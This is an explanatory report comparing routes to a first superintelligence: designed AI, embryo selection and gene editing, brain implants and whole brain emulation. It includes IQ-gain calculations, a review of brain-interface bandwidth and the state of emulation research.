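# Will the first superintelligence be an AI or an enhanced human mind, and what follows for safety planning?

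## What counts as a superintelligence, an enhanced human and an emulation

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind or system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Most discussion concerns artificial intelligence, but biologists or engineers might also create a superintelligence by raising the intelligence of living people with genes, drugs or implants, or by copying a particular human brain into a computer. Which route succeeds first matters for planning against catastrophe, because a powerful machine and a powerful person may call for different precautions.

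The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with other people. This rules out a chess program, however strong, and a person who is only slightly better than everyone else at everything. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so an enhanced human could qualify in principle.

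His book *Superintelligence* (2014) loosened the comparison a little. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the book's definition as a mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Exceeding humans in general is easier than exceeding the best of them, and the difference could determine whether a gifted person with an enhanced brain counts as a superintelligence, so the stricter 1998 comparison is the better one to use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard still: AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, without necessarily doing it better than people do.

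### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He considered only machines, but he thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that the first machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

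In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and widened it to cover four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers could reach it, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could bind people and computers very closely, or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the term intelligence amplification for working with the human mind rather than replacing it, and thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He argued that building up from an existing mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one.

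That argument assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build it. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation about his book, doubted this and said that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep insight. Vinge also used "amplification" broadly, to include chess teams of humans and computers, groupware and the whole Internet. In the narrower sense needed for comparing routes, an enhanced human is a living person whose own intelligence has been raised by genetic, medical or electronic means, which excludes someone who just uses a good computer.

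Bostrom's book lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. It also distinguishes how a superintelligence arises from how it is superior, since the two are easy to confuse.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Another summary from the reading group, *Superintelligence 5*, describes the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a brain emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis claim is consistent with that speed, since four hours would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thought, or about four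 and a half years without sleep.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Leo and Pablo write in *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom's example is "MegaEarth", a planet with so many people that if one in ten billion were a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at once. Its population would be seven quadrillion, about a million times that of the Earth when he wrote.

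Commenters under *Superintelligence 5* disputed how much difference such numbers would make. One pointed out that Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million inhabitants. Citing his own count, which he had not posted, he claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised and its results are spread. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The figures are too informal to rely on, but under either explanation scientific output grows more slowly than the number of scientists.

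The third form, quality superintelligence, is a mind at least as fast as a human one and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot. Vinge drew nearly the same line in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. Quality is the hardest form to measure because nobody has given "ten times the quality" a meaning as plain as that of "ten times the speed".

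The forms suit different tasks. A collective needs work that divides into parallel parts, and communication between its members slows it down. A single fast mind has neither limit. But Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all reach the same results.

### What separates one route from the next

Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) divides the machine routes into three, according to how much of the human brain each one copies. In designed AI (Eth's "de novo AGI"), programmers devise the algorithms. In brain-inspired AI ("neuromorphic AGI"), researchers study the human brain and borrow some key features of its architecture. In emulation ("whole brain emulation"), they scan one particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer.

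Designed AI and brain-inspired AI differ in what they require. Eth judged that sufficiently advanced computing hardware and AI research would be enough for designed AI, whereas brain-inspired AI needs hardware and neuroscience. A project is therefore designed AI if it could continue without any further discoveries about brains. Today's language models are designed AI, even though the basic units of their networks owe something to early ideas about nerve cells.

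Emulation differs from brain-inspired AI in that it reproduces a particular person. The emulation has to think and act as that person would, with the same memories and ways of making decisions. Brain-inspired AI requires a better conceptual understanding of how brains work, while emulation requires more detail and presumably more computing power, because the model must include much that a designer would leave out.

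Some projects would fall between the two, such as Eth's example of simulating a generic human brain. Bostrom, in The Conversation, expected the technology to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs and personality. Such a mind might be clever, but it would not be an emulation in the sense used here, and nobody could assume that it had kept the original person's character.

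The remaining routes begin with a living person. Biological enhancement changes the brain or its development, for instance through drugs or embryo selection (choosing among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation according to a genetic prediction). The thinking stays in living tissue and runs at the speed of neurons, whereas anyone who holds an emulation's files could copy them, edit them or run them faster. A brain-computer interface adds a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Its user loses the gain when the device is off, which doesn't happen with a biological change.

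Both kinds of change can produce an enhanced human. Strong enhancement means a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points or more.

The hardest boundary to draw is between a brain-computer interface and designed AI, because the device may connect its user to an AI that does most of the thinking. How to classify such a system depends on where the thinking takes place.

### Four hard cases

A person with an IQ of 200 would have a human mind and would very probably not be a superintelligence. He or she might lead the world in several sciences without also greatly outperforming the best novelist, negotiator and surgeon. IQ scores rank people against one another, usually on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 is therefore 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal curve predicts for roughly one person in 77 billion. That is more people than are alive, so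 no test has a comparison group for such a score.

Bostrom similarly remarks, in a text reproduced on organism.earth, that from a wider perspective a dull person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds". A top test score would not show that someone is a superintelligence either, since Vinge estimated in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Nor would the score alone make someone an enhanced human, because the ability must come from an intervention such as genome editing rather than from luck at birth.

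A researcher who directs thousands of AI agents is harder to classify, because Bostrom's writings support different answers. In 1998 he denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His later category of collective superintelligence includes systems with many members. Much of his 1998 objection would not apply to agents that share their results and answer through a single interface, since one could talk to them.

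Whether a researcher working with AI agents counts as a superintelligence depends on how well they perform together. If they finish a laboratory's yearly work in a week, they are very productive, but they are a superintelligence only if they greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Even then, the researcher's own mind is unchanged, and the combined system is not a human mind. If the agents would perform as well without the researcher, the superintelligence is a designed AI with a human supervisor.

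The same check works for an implant user whose answers come from an AI. If the AI composes the answer and the implant delivers it, the user can look things up very quickly. The AI may be superintelligent, but the user's mind is still human and no cleverer than before. Even a perfect link would not change this, because it would only move information. Vinge estimated that a tap into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but he warned that simply placing a grid of high-bandwidth receivers in a brain would not work.

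A closer union of person and machine would be judged differently. Vinge imagined interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. That description seems fair if neither the brain nor the machine could have produced the answer alone. Eth discussed one such proposal, in which people act more or less as the limbic system (the part of the brain associated with emotion and drive) of an AGI that carries out their wishes. He saw two difficulties. Joining an AI to the processing of a living brain is physically hard, and the combination could go no faster than its human part, so a separate AI would surely be faster.

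An emulation running at five times human speed is a human mind by the test that matters here, because it thinks as the person it was copied from would. It is not an enhanced human, because it is not a living person. It is not a superintelligence either. It would need a year to do five years of doctoral work, and in the afternoon that Bostrom's fast emulation takes to write a thesis, it would do only twenty hours of thinking. It also couldn't solve a problem that the original person could never solve. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) went further and found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. His view is reasonable at five times human speed but seems too strong at the extreme, since a mind that did years of thinking in an afternoon would reach most results before any human rival.

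No sharp line separates thinking five times faster than a human from thinking ten thousand times faster, and an emulation might not stay at five for long. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a figure of 10,000 times, even assuming that a computer needs a thousand sequential steps to imitate each neuron spike. Both figures assume enough hardware, and the first working emulation may have very little to spare.

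### What "first" means

"The first superintelligence" can mean at least three things: the first mind far above the human range, the first that can improve itself, or the first that can dominate events. Bostrom's account of how a machine's intelligence might grow distinguishes them. *Superintelligence 6* outlines a machine that passes human level and later reaches a "crossover", after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. It then matches the whole of human civilisation, and after that reaches strong superintelligence.

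Other minds could acquire these properties in a different order, or never acquire some of them. A seed AI, as Bostrom calls it, is a modest program that can improve its own architecture, so it has the second property long before the first. An emulation might be able to edit its own code while it was still only as capable as the person it copied. An enhanced human could in principle be far more capable than everyone else but have no way to alter an adult brain any further.

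Superintelligence is also different from power over events. Eth warned against confusing an intelligence "takeoff" with a "takeover", and observed that none of the world's seven billion human-level minds had taken it over. A superintelligence might lack the goal of dominating or the access to do so, and a far less capable system might do great damage through a few strong skills.

In this report, "the first superintelligence" means the first mind or system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. It need not be able to improve itself or dominate events, so anyone whose argument depends on either ability has to show that the superintelligence in question has it.

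## How far genes and implants could raise human intelligence

Where the law allows it, a couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos with a genetic test for intelligence and expect a gain of a few IQ points. Every genetic method that might raise intelligence substantially depends on at least one step that nobody has yet performed reliably in humans. Brain implants have restored lost abilities to paralysed patients, but they have not made healthy people cleverer.

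### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection starts with a normal IVF cycle, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs and lets the embryos grow for a few days. The clinic then takes one or more cells from each embryo and reads their DNA at many points across the genome. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score for intelligence, and a doctor transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb.

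The method works because brothers and sisters differ. Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's genes, and a polygenic score predicts part of the resulting spread in IQ. The average gain over an embryo picked at random is:

expected gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The other term, s, is the standard deviation of the part of IQ that the score predicts, measured among sibling embryos.

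*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much IQ could be gained by selecting among embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper's results, the standard deviation of IQ among siblings is between 7 and 11 points, and the paper conservatively uses 7.5. The highest of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The same numbers put the average gap between the lowest and highest of ten siblings at 23 points.

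A spread of 7.5 points requires an extremely good score, one that explains half of the population's variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and roughly half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, so a score that explains a share R² of the population's variance gives a spread of s = 15 × √(R²/2). Even considering the gains such a spread would allow, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

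### What real scores deliver

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues used the polygenic scores then available to simulate selection among embryos, based on the genomes of real families and of unrelated people. Choosing the best of five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, raised expected IQ by about 2.5 points. The best of five is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above average, so the standard deviation of siblings' predicted IQs was about 2.2 points, less than a third of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

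Statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev's newsletter article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a 2022 study in which a genetic score predicted IQ with an accuracy of 4.9 percent. If that figure is the share of variance explained, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain 3.6 IQ points. Gusev also simulated 100,000 families using the most accurate score that this type of genetic study could ever produce, and found that the same choice would gain 6 points.

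*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, gives a higher ceiling of 9 IQ points, based on an estimate that common genetic variants explain at least 33 percent of the variance in intelligence. With the polygenic scores available at the time, it estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points, or less than 1 point after the usual losses of embryos in IVF.

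| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Basis | Predicted spread among siblings (s) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4% | implied by the result of Karavani and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 4.9% | accuracy that Gusev gives | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| about 13.5% | implied by Gusev's ceiling | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 33% | *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
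| 50% | implied by Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The ceilings of 6 and 9 points probably differ because estimates from unrelated people are too high for this purpose. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a companion to the 2019 study, explains that part of a score's success comes from predicting a person's ancestry, or the genes of the parents and so the home they provide. Sibling embryos have the same ancestry and parents, so a score is less accurate at telling them apart. The lower ceiling is therefore safer for planning. The formula will also convert any newer score's accuracy into IQ points, if its makers measured that accuracy among siblings.

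Better scores help more than extra embryos do. Doubling the variance that a score explains raises the gain by 41 percent, while doubling the number of embryos from five to ten raises it by 32 percent, and from ten to twenty by 21 percent. A hundred embryos would give 2.2 times the gain from five, so Carmi Lab's claim that even hundreds would not double the gain is slightly too pessimistic if the comparison is with five. But no couple gets a hundred embryos from ordinary IVF, and even a hundred would not allow strong enhancement. With a score as good as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, a 30-point gain from one round of selection would still take about 20,000 embryos.

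All these figures are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. In families averaging ten children, Carmi Lab found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, and height scores are much more accurate than IQ scores. The scores also work much worse for people without European ancestry. Higher IQ is genetically correlated with anorexia and autism, so parents who select for IQ might unknowingly raise their children's risk of both.

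Doctors have little direct evidence about the outcome of polygenic embryo screening for any trait. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 medical review, describes it as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* tested breast cancer scores in families and embryos and found that the differences between embryos were usually modest. It concluded that clinics should not use polygenic screening on its own in everyday care.

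Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book. Selecting the best of five embryos with the 2019 scores therefore adds slightly fewer points than the average gained in a decade of that period.

### Repeating the selection

Much larger gains would require many generations of selection, which stem cells might compress into a few years. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would test a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores. It would turn stem cells from these embryos into eggs and sperm, cross them to make a new batch of embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature, so ten rounds could take about five years. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute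 (MIRI), dates the institute's first description of the idea to 2009.

According to Slate, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Ten gains of 11.5 points would add up to 115, but the real total could be higher or lower because crosses between unrelated donors add new variation and selection reduces it. Both totals depend on a score far better than any in the table's first two rows. With a spread of 2.3 points among siblings, ten rounds would add at most about 36 points, and the score would probably become less accurate as the embryos grew less like the people researchers used to develop it.

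People also disagree about whether the effects of genes simply add up. One commenter under *SRG 4* objected that a variant's effect depends on which other variants a person has. Others replied that adding the effects together explains most of the heritability of traits such as height and intelligence. The reply is convincing within the normal human range, where geneticists can check their predictions against living people. The largest figures are extrapolations, because nobody can check predictions 100 IQ points above the average.

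Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived. Even such people might fall short of superintelligence. A commenter under *SRG 4* pointed out that someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann would still lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field.

The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Biologists have done it in mice and bred live pups from the eggs. A human version would have to reproduce the chemical marks that normal development places on the DNA of eggs and sperm, since errors in these marks can cause serious disorders. Inbreeding is another problem with repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom noted that the laboratory would have to either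 use a large pool of donors or devote some of its selection effort to removing harmful recessive genes. The children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, which might put many parents off.

### Choosing chromosomes and editing genes

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who favours strong enhancement, suggested making eggs and sperm from stem cells and combining this with repeated selection, repeated editing or chromosome selection. He made the suggestion in the comments under his essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for "human intelligence amplification").

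In chromosome selection, a laboratory would choose the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome and combine them in one embryo. Ordinary embryo selection can only choose among combinations produced by chance. Excluding the sex chromosomes, each parent has 22 pairs, so the laboratory would make 44 choices. In a rough calculation that divides the predicted variation evenly among those choices, taking the better copy every time gives a gain of about 5.3 × s, compared with 1.54 × s for the best of ten embryos. The gain is about 40 points if s is 7.5, Shulman and Bostrom's figure, and about 12 points if s is 2.3.

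Cell biologists have moved single chromosomes between mouse and human cells in culture. Chromosome selection in humans would be much harder, because a laboratory would have to identify each chosen chromosome without destroying it and then assemble a complete set in a cell that could develop normally.

Gene editing could give an embryo helpful variants that neither parent carries, but a large gain in intelligence would take many edits. *Embryo editing*, an analysis of the likely gains, estimates that the strongest variant in a 2015 study of intelligence adds about half an IQ point. At that rate, a gain of 30 points would take about 60 edits, and the real number would be higher because the other variants have smaller effects. Geneticists also don't usually know which variant causes an effect. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a study may identify one that is only near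 the cause, and editing it would do nothing.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had targeted one gene, hoping to protect them from HIV, and scientists widely condemned the experiment as reckless. The risk would grow with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm elsewhere in the genome, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 37 percent chance of avoiding such harm.

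Repeated editing is meant to get around this. The laboratory would edit stem cells a few genes at a time, read the whole genome after each round and discard any damaged cells. It would make an egg or sperm only at the end, so this method also depends on the technique that has worked in mice. By late 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics had announced work towards editing embryos, with the stated aim of preventing disease.

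Editing genes in the adult brain could raise the intelligence of people who are already alive. Researchers have corrected disease mutations in the brains of living mice, but a disease caused by one mutation is a much simpler target than intelligence. The editing tool would have to reach a large share of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. The edits might also come too late, because many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is developing.

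### The wait for children to grow up

A child conceived by a new method needs about 20 years before they can do research. This delay applies to every method that acts before birth, and money can do little to shorten it.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that strong enhancement would take about 50 years, allowing a decade for development and 20 years for each of two generations. The commenter reasoned that regulators would want one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before they allowed larger changes in the next. The commenter called the estimate a wild guess and admitted to not having really looked into the subject.

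Benson-Tilsen replied that strong genetic enhancement could plausibly be technically ready in 5 to 10 years with roughly $200 million to $1 billion in funding. This was also a guess, and he accepted that the children would still have to grow up, that few parents would use the method at first and that regulation would slow it down. He and the commenter disagree less than it seems, because his 5 to 10 years is the time until the first conception, while the commenter's 50 years is the time until strongly enhanced adults exist.

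If work starts in late 2026 and follows Benson-Tilsen's timing, the first enhanced children would be conceived between about 2031 and 2036 and turn 20 between about 2052 and 2057. The commenter's guess puts this in the mid-2070s. The earlier dates are closer to a best case than a forecast, because they require investors to provide the money immediately, a laboratory to solve the problem of human eggs and sperm on schedule, and a government to allow strong changes without first watching a more cautiously modified generation grow up. Many forecasts have AI reaching human level before those dates.

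Highly intelligent twenty-year-olds would also have to train before they could lead a field. They might learn faster than other students, but experiments and collaboration take time for everyone. But if the gains were big enough to produce even a few hundred people more able than any scientist now working, that small group could have a large effect on research.

### What brain implants restore

Brain implants avoid the delay because they work in adults. Current trials involve people with paralysis, for whom an implant replaces a damaged path from the brain to the muscles. Electrodes record neural activity while the patient tries to move or speak, and a computer learns which patterns go with which movements, sounds or words.

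The results from brain implants are impressive as medicine. In the PRIME study of Neuralink's implant, participants controlled a cursor at up to 8.0 bits per second, compared with about 10 for a standard mouse, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026). One participant used the device for 69 hours in one week. A review of speech implants, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), describes a system that decoded silent attempts at speech at 47.5 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The first output came about a second after the system detected an attempt to speak.

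Other implants produce a voice directly, without choosing words from a list. In one trial covered by the same review, the patient's voice was expressive, but strangers could not reliably understand it. Listeners picked the right sentence from six options 94 percent of the time, but when they wrote down what they heard without options, the median error rate was 44 percent of words. Patients have also started to use implants outside supervised sessions, and *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) lists a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper on long-term independent use for speech and cursor control.

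Speeds in words per minute can overstate how much information a system conveys. The system with 1,024 words reached 90.9 words a minute when the patient chose from 50 set phrases, but picking one phrase out of 50 conveys at most 5.6 bits, however long the phrase is. Choosing a word from 1,024 conveys at most 10 bits, so 47.5 words a minute is below 8 bits per second even if the computer makes no errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts ordinary speech at about 39 bits per second, averaged across 17 languages.

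*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) proposes a measure that corrects for small vocabularies. A system's score is the information it conveys about the words it supports, multiplied by the probability that the user wants to say one of those words. If a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words, a system that supports 50 of them and never makes a mistake on those scores 0.28 bits per word, while one that supports all 1,000 and is right half the time scores 3.98. The first system would rank higher on accuracy alone.

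By any of these measures, current implants bring paralysed patients closer to what a healthy person can do with a hand or a voice, but they would not make a healthy person faster.

### Would more bandwidth help people keep up with AI?

Supporters of enhancement implants expect much higher data rates in future. They argue that AI systems are becoming more capable while people still exchange information with computers slowly, by typing and speaking. In their view, a fast enough connection would let the brain use an AI almost as another part of itself, so people could keep pace as AI improved. Neuralink has described its aim as symbiosis with artificial intelligence. Trent McConaghy makes a similar case in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, discussing his essay on brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to compete with superintelligent AI.

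*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and a healthy person would accept the risk only for a large benefit. Bostrom mentioned a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. He also pointed out that people already have excellent connections to computers. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex that is very good at extracting meaning from them, so nobody needs an implant to use the Internet.

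Bostrom's third objection is the strongest because better surgery would not remove it. Extra data would do little for thinking unless the brain could process it faster, and that processing involves almost the whole brain. To speed it up, engineers would have to build a replacement for most of the brain, and anyone who could do that would already have human-level AI and would not need to implant it in a person. Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another's brains, since each brain represents concepts in its own way.

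These objections apply mostly to information going into the brain. People see far more in a second than they can say or type, so supporters of implants can reply that the real bottleneck is output. But it doesn't follow that people form thoughts faster than they can express them.

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister studied the speed of human behaviour in bits per second. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, their method counts only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. When someone types, pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries roughly one bit, because readers can guess most letters from context, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for movement, perception and memory. They estimated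 total sensory input at about a billion bits per second, or 100 million times as much.

If thought runs at about 10 bits per second, most of a faster implant's capacity would go unused. Zheng and Meister remarked, half in jest, that someone typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone talking on the phone, and people can already speak to a computer without surgery.

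*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object to this figure. They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. They may well be right, and an implant that tapped into motor control might steer a complex robot very well. It would be less useful for research, which depends heavily on deliberate thought.

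The implant company Paradromics objects that the conclusion follows only if 10 bits per second captures everything meaningful about being human. Speaking involves more than 100 muscles, a search through tens of thousands of words and constant attention to the listener, yet the words carry only about 40 bits per second. Paradromics has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point is reasonable. A low rate of output does not show that the work behind it is simple or that it could go faster. Matt Angle of Paradromics writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour consistently stay below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks.

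Jiang acknowledges that nobody has measured whether the brain forms plans or ideas much faster than the body can express them, because every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies. He doubts that it does, partly because the brain evolved to control a body. Several brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds. This supports his view only indirectly, since abstract thought need not run at the speed of muscles.

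Jiang also argues, more practically, that a sensitive implant would pick up words the user was reading, imagining or deciding not to say, as well as those the user meant to send. The user would have to confirm which words to send, which takes time. Better prediction would spare the user some of these decisions, but at high data rates the need for approval would limit how fast the implant could send words.

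Implanting skills directly into the brain looks even harder. To transfer piano playing, for example, Jiang says a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscle control and past experience. He leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge. He also thinks stimulation might help people learn faster by guiding changes in the brain.

### Where the added intelligence would be

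When an implant connects its user to an AI, most of the added intelligence may be in the computer. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a set of slides in favour of implants, describes a progression in stages. At first the brain does most of the thinking, because a slow connection limits what the computer can contribute. As the connection improves, the computer's share grows until it far exceeds the brain's, though the slides describe the combined mind as "all still you". In the last stage, competition and the risk from AI push people to give up the biological part, leaving a mind that runs entirely on silicon.

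Even if such a mind kept its owner's memories and sense of identity, its intelligence would have come from progress in AI. The implant would not be an alternative to building a very powerful AI, because it would need one to connect to. That AI would also have to be safe before the connection was made, because the user would depend on it for most of their thinking.

The person might still matter by deciding what the AI should do. At 10 bits per second, someone awake for sixteen hours can make choices totaling 576,000 bits, or about 72 kilobytes. That is plenty for setting goals and settling important questions, but far too little for checking everything a fast AI produces. The user would have to trust most of the work, just as a person with a keyboard does.

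A trial could measure how much the implant itself contributes. Researchers would give two groups the same AI and the same research problems, with one group using implants and the other using screens, keyboards and speech. Any advantage for the implant group would be the benefit of the implant, and the other group's results would show how much people can gain from AI without surgery.

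## Whole brain emulation: what it needs and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation would copy one particular human brain into a computer, where the mind would run without living tissue. As of late 2026, nobody has convincingly emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections in a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain, and their models reproduce a few of the animals' behaviours.

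In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described emulation as an engineering project, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then. Like the roadmap, it distinguishes simulations from emulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

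### Recording, mapping and running a brain

Building an emulation involves recording how neurons behave, mapping how they connect, and combining the results in a running model with a body.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. In calcium imaging, they alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This covers many neurons at once but typically captures only 1 to 30 frames a second, too few to show every electrical pulse, or spike. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Modellers use some of the recordings to set unknown values in the model and keep the rest to test its predictions.

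To map a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The resulting map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but it contains little about the molecules at each connection, or synapse, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next.

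The running model represents neurons with equations. The simplest common version adds up a neuron's incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and produces a spike when the total passes a threshold. More realistic versions track the flow of charged atoms through each part of the cell and need far more computing power. The model also needs a real or virtual body, so that its activity can produce movement and the movement can change its sensory input.

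| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about half | complete | crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | about 80% | imaged, proofreading under way | holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | many in the top third of the brain | complete | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | activity in parts of the cortex |
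| Human | 86 billion | about 100 with one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | a reflex eye movement, far below real speed |

The figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who expect mapping to scale up to large brains much more easily than recording. Microscopes can image preserved tissue over many years, but recording has to happen while the brain is alive. Light also scatters so much in tissue that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse's brain. In mammals, modellers will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

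Researchers can use small animals to test whether a brain's wiring predicts its activity. One team recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish for about two hours and is now mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain, which will let researchers compare the wiring with the recorded activity.

### A worm that still resists emulation

The millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should be the easiest case. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a community project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it does not yet find food by smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn.

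A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects a simulated brain to a body and an environment, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. The model includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its builders checked their model cells against electrical measurements from five representative neurons and derived the settings for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

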